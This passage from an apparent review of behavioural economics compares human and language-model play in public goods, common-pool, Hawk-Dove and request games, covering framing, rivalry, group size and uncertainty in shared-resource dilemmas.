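The direction of the effect is consistent here but not in the wider literature. Of ten earlier comparisons that Gächter and colleagues list in the 2017 study, four found more cooperation in giving games, one found less and five found no significant difference. To see whether chance could produce this mixture, they simulated 1,000 experiments by drawing 60 of their own participants at random for each version. Cooperation was lower in the taking version in 70% of the simulations. An effect of this size is real on average but easy to miss in a single experiment.

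The two versions differ most in how people respond to one another. Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do for each possible average choice by the other members. In the giving version, 64% were conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when others do, compared with 42% in the taking version. Keeping groups together therefore helped less in the taking version. In the giving version, the average pool was twice as large in fixed groups as in groups that changed every round, while in the taking version the difference was not statistically significant. This matters for a quota because its users meet again every minute. When players could pay to punish one another, they punished low cooperation more heavily in the taking version, and the gap between the versions disappeared.

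The starting point also seems to affect what people notice. In Isler and colleagues' experiments, 62% of participants in the taking version correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most, compared with 44% in the giving version. In the taking version, 60% correctly identified the choice that was best for the group, compared with 75% in the giving version. Cooperation was 13.5 percentage points higher in the giving version among decisions made within five seconds, but only 1.4 points higher among those that took more than ten seconds. Attention is probably not the whole explanation, because the 2022 study by Gächter and colleagues found fewer conditional cooperators in the taking version even after controlling for misunderstandings.

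In the dictator game, one person alone decides how to split money with another. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and found that people were somewhat more generous when they took money from the other person than when they gave it, so the word "taking" does not make people selfish in general. The other person cannot reciprocate in this game, which fits the idea that the gap in public goods games comes from weaker reciprocity.

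### Whether wording affects models in the same way

In the nearest comparison for language models, Kumar and colleagues found that 41 models, like people, played somewhat more selfishly when they took from a pool than when they contributed to one. Part of that difference may come from slightly different payoffs. Models also respond to wording unrelated to giving or taking. In Huynh and colleagues' three-agent public goods game, cooperation usually fell faster with a Vietnamese prompt than with an English one.

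Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models one decision in each of two four-player games. In one game, each model could extract up to 30 tokens from a common resource, and in the other it could contribute up to 30 tokens towards a threshold of 60. Some prompts included a pre-filled choice, such as an extraction of 18, with a sentence saying the model could change it. The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the pre-filled number with and without the suggestion.

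In both games, models were more likely to choose a number when it was pre-filled. In the extraction game, this effect was strongest at 18, close to what a selfish player would take in equilibrium. The effect was weaker when the prompt invited the model to "select whatever number you prefer", especially in the extraction game. The same model could follow the pre-filled number under one wording and almost ignore it under another.

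Montero-Porras and colleagues warn that they can't attribute differences between the games to giving and taking, because the payoffs also differ in shape. They cite a 2025 study by Engel and colleagues in which framing changed models' play in the Prisoner's Dilemma much as it changes people's. No one appears to have given models the exact pair of games that Gächter and colleagues used. The evidence so far suggests that models are sensitive to wording, but not that they will show the human gap of five to seventeen points.

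### When players compete over shares

The giving and taking versions compared in the table above are all linear public goods games, because each token that goes to the group adds the same amount to every member's earnings. In a common-pool game with rivalry, players compete over how much of the return each one gets. Walker, Gardner and Ostrom's version, which Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, analyse, has eight players. One who takes x units when the whole group takes X earns

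$$10+18x-0.25\,xX.$$

Each unit one player takes reduces a second player's earnings by 0.25 for every unit the second player takes, so a player who takes nothing loses nothing. In the linear public goods game, a free-rider instead reduces every other member's earnings by the same amount, whatever that member does. Members also divide the good, but equally, so nobody can gain a larger share.

In *The Role of Rivalry*, Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) tested whether people respond to this difference. Their public goods game and common-pool game had the same best outcome for the group but different selfish equilibria. In both games, play began fairly close to the best outcome and quickly moved to that game's equilibrium. Their working paper, *The Role of Rivalry. Public Goods versus Common-Pool Resources*, argues that a single game structure cannot represent both situations because of rivalry.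 This is compatible with Dawes's proof, which covers linear games.

Falk and colleagues emphasise how similar common-pool and public goods games look once people have gained experience. In Walker and colleagues' common-pool game, the group would do best by taking 36 units in total, and selfish players would take 64. In the final round, average totals in six sets of groups ranged from 60 to 78. Across 12 public goods experiments with 1,042 participants, 73% contributed nothing in the final round. The selfish prediction therefore works fairly well in both games by the end, provided that it is calculated from the payoffs of the game being played. Using public goods payoffs for a common-pool game would give the wrong equilibrium.

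The payoff formula also predicts that larger groups of selfish players waste more of the possible gain from the resource, even though each player takes less. In a group of n, each player takes 72/(n + 1) units, which is 14.4 in a group of four, 8 in a group of eight and less than 2 in a group of forty. The total taken rises from 57.6 to 64 and then to about 70, and the group keeps only 64%, 40% and 10% of the greatest possible gain.

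Fair-minded players may not prevent this. Falk and colleagues assume that some people dislike earning either more or less than others. They hold back if everyone else does, but if the others are greedy, they may take more than a selfish player would, because that reduces the others' lead. In equilibria where everyone takes the same amount, one selfish member brings the whole group to the selfish outcome. If a quarter of people are selfish, a random group of eight has a 10% chance of having no selfish members, and a random group of forty has a chance of about one in 100,000.

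Talking helps more than the model of purely selfish players predicts. In the common-pool experiments, groups achieved 21% of the possible net gain without communication, 55% with one opportunity to talk and 73% with repeated opportunities. Letting people fine one another reduced overuse, but after subtracting the cost of the fines, the groups were about as well off as without them.

The effect of rivalry carries over to LLM agents only if they change their behavior in response to payoffs. In Huynh and colleagues' three-agent game, all three models contributed more when the multiplier was higher. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) varied the multiplier, the starting budget and the cost and effect of punishment, and the models mostly behaved the same way. Llama-3.3-70B still became more cooperative over time, and o1-mini became less cooperative. The human results apply more directly to operators,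 who are people and can change an agent's settings when it keeps losing work.

### Hawk-Dove in the laboratory

In *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008) had 94 students in Bari play Hawk-Dove in pairs for 20,000 lire, about €10. Two doves received half each, a hawk and a dove received three quarters and one quarter, and two hawks received nothing. Subtracting a quarter of the money, the least a dove can get, from every payoff gives the standard game with V equal to half the money and K equal to all of it. V/K is therefore 0.5, and in the mixed equilibrium each player plays hawk half the time.

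Each student stated how they would respond to a hawk and to a dove. The researchers classified 53% as self-interested, because they would play hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk. Another 30% would play dove against either, 6% would always play hawk, and 5% would copy the other player. The remaining 5% mixed the two actions equally. Overall, 83% leaned towards giving way to a hawk.

Neugebauer and colleagues attribute the lack of reciprocity to the payoffs. In a public goods game, cooperation increases the group's total. Two doves who share, however, earn no more together than a dove and a hawk who takes the larger part, so a player who wants to help the group has no reason to play dove against another dove. The same holds for a quota when only one agent grabs, because nothing is wasted until a second agent does too.

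The experiment supports Hawk-Dove's prediction that people back down when fighting costs more than the prize. It doesn't test the running example, where V/K is 2.4 and fighting is the better reply even to a hawk. Because it used pairs, it also can't show how the number of hawks changes in larger groups. Boyce (2013) varied group size in a contest where people could produce, fight or contribute to protecting property. Larger groups had more conflict and produced less. This is a reason not to assume that people fight less in larger groups, although the contest's payoffs differ from Hawk-Dove's.

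Early evidence from models suggests an even stronger tendency to play dove. In *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024), GPT-4o chose dove every time in a two-player game, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did so about two thirds of the time. The paper's explanation is that the models chose dove to avoid the worst payoff. Feedback on GPT-4o's reasoning cut its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 97% to 23%, but didn't change its choice of dove. Both models are old. A single hawk could also easily exploit a group that always plays dove.

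### Asking for a share of an uncertain pool

Amnon Rapoport, David Budescu, Ramzi Suleiman and others have studied the request game, in which everyone gets nothing if the requests exceed the pool. In many of their experiments, players know only the range within which the pool's size will fall. Suppose every size between a and b is equally likely, and the other players ask for Y in total. A player who asks for x then expects

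$$x\,\frac{b-Y-x}{b-a},$$

provided that the requests add up to at least a. This is largest when x is half of b − Y. If all n players follow that rule, each asks for b/(n + 1).

The table applies this to a pool that averages 60 units, assuming players care only about the expected amount. For a pool of exactly 60, it uses the equilibrium in which everyone asks for an equal share.

| Size of the pool | Each of four asks for | Chance that four get their requests | Chance that forty do |
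|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 to 70 | 14 | 70% | 9% |
| 40 to 80 | 16 | 40% | 5% |
| 0 to 120 | 24 | 20% | 2% |

So uncertainty does more damage in larger groups. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (1995) reports two experiments that supported the main qualitative predictions of the equilibrium theory, but both used groups of five, so they don't test the effect of group size. Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, studied 83 pairs over many rounds. Uncertainty about the resource predicted how much people took, but uncertainty about the other player did not.

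The order of requests matters too. If four selfish players take turns requesting units from a pool of random size between 0 and 120, and each sees the earlier requests, they ask for 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 units. Under an equal-share rule, they would all ask for the same amount. In *Sequential Requests from Randomly Distributed Shared Resources*, people's requests consistently depended on their position and the amount of uncertainty. They therefore didn't follow a simple equal-share rule, although the study also tested a modified version that starts from the equal share.

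Real users may also maintain the resource they consume. In *Linking Appropriation of Common Resources and Provision of Public Goods*, Botelho, Dinar and colleagues combined requests from an uncertain pool with contributions to a public good, and found that linking the two slowed the pool's destruction.

LLM agents that habitually ask for an equal share could do better when the pool's size is uncertain. If the pool holds between 40 and 80 units and everyone asks for an equal share of 60, the requests succeed half the time in a group of any size, compared with 5% of the time for forty selfish players. Models' defaults in other games don't settle whether they would ask for equal shares here, and neither do the El Farol experiments, where agents could request only one unit or none.
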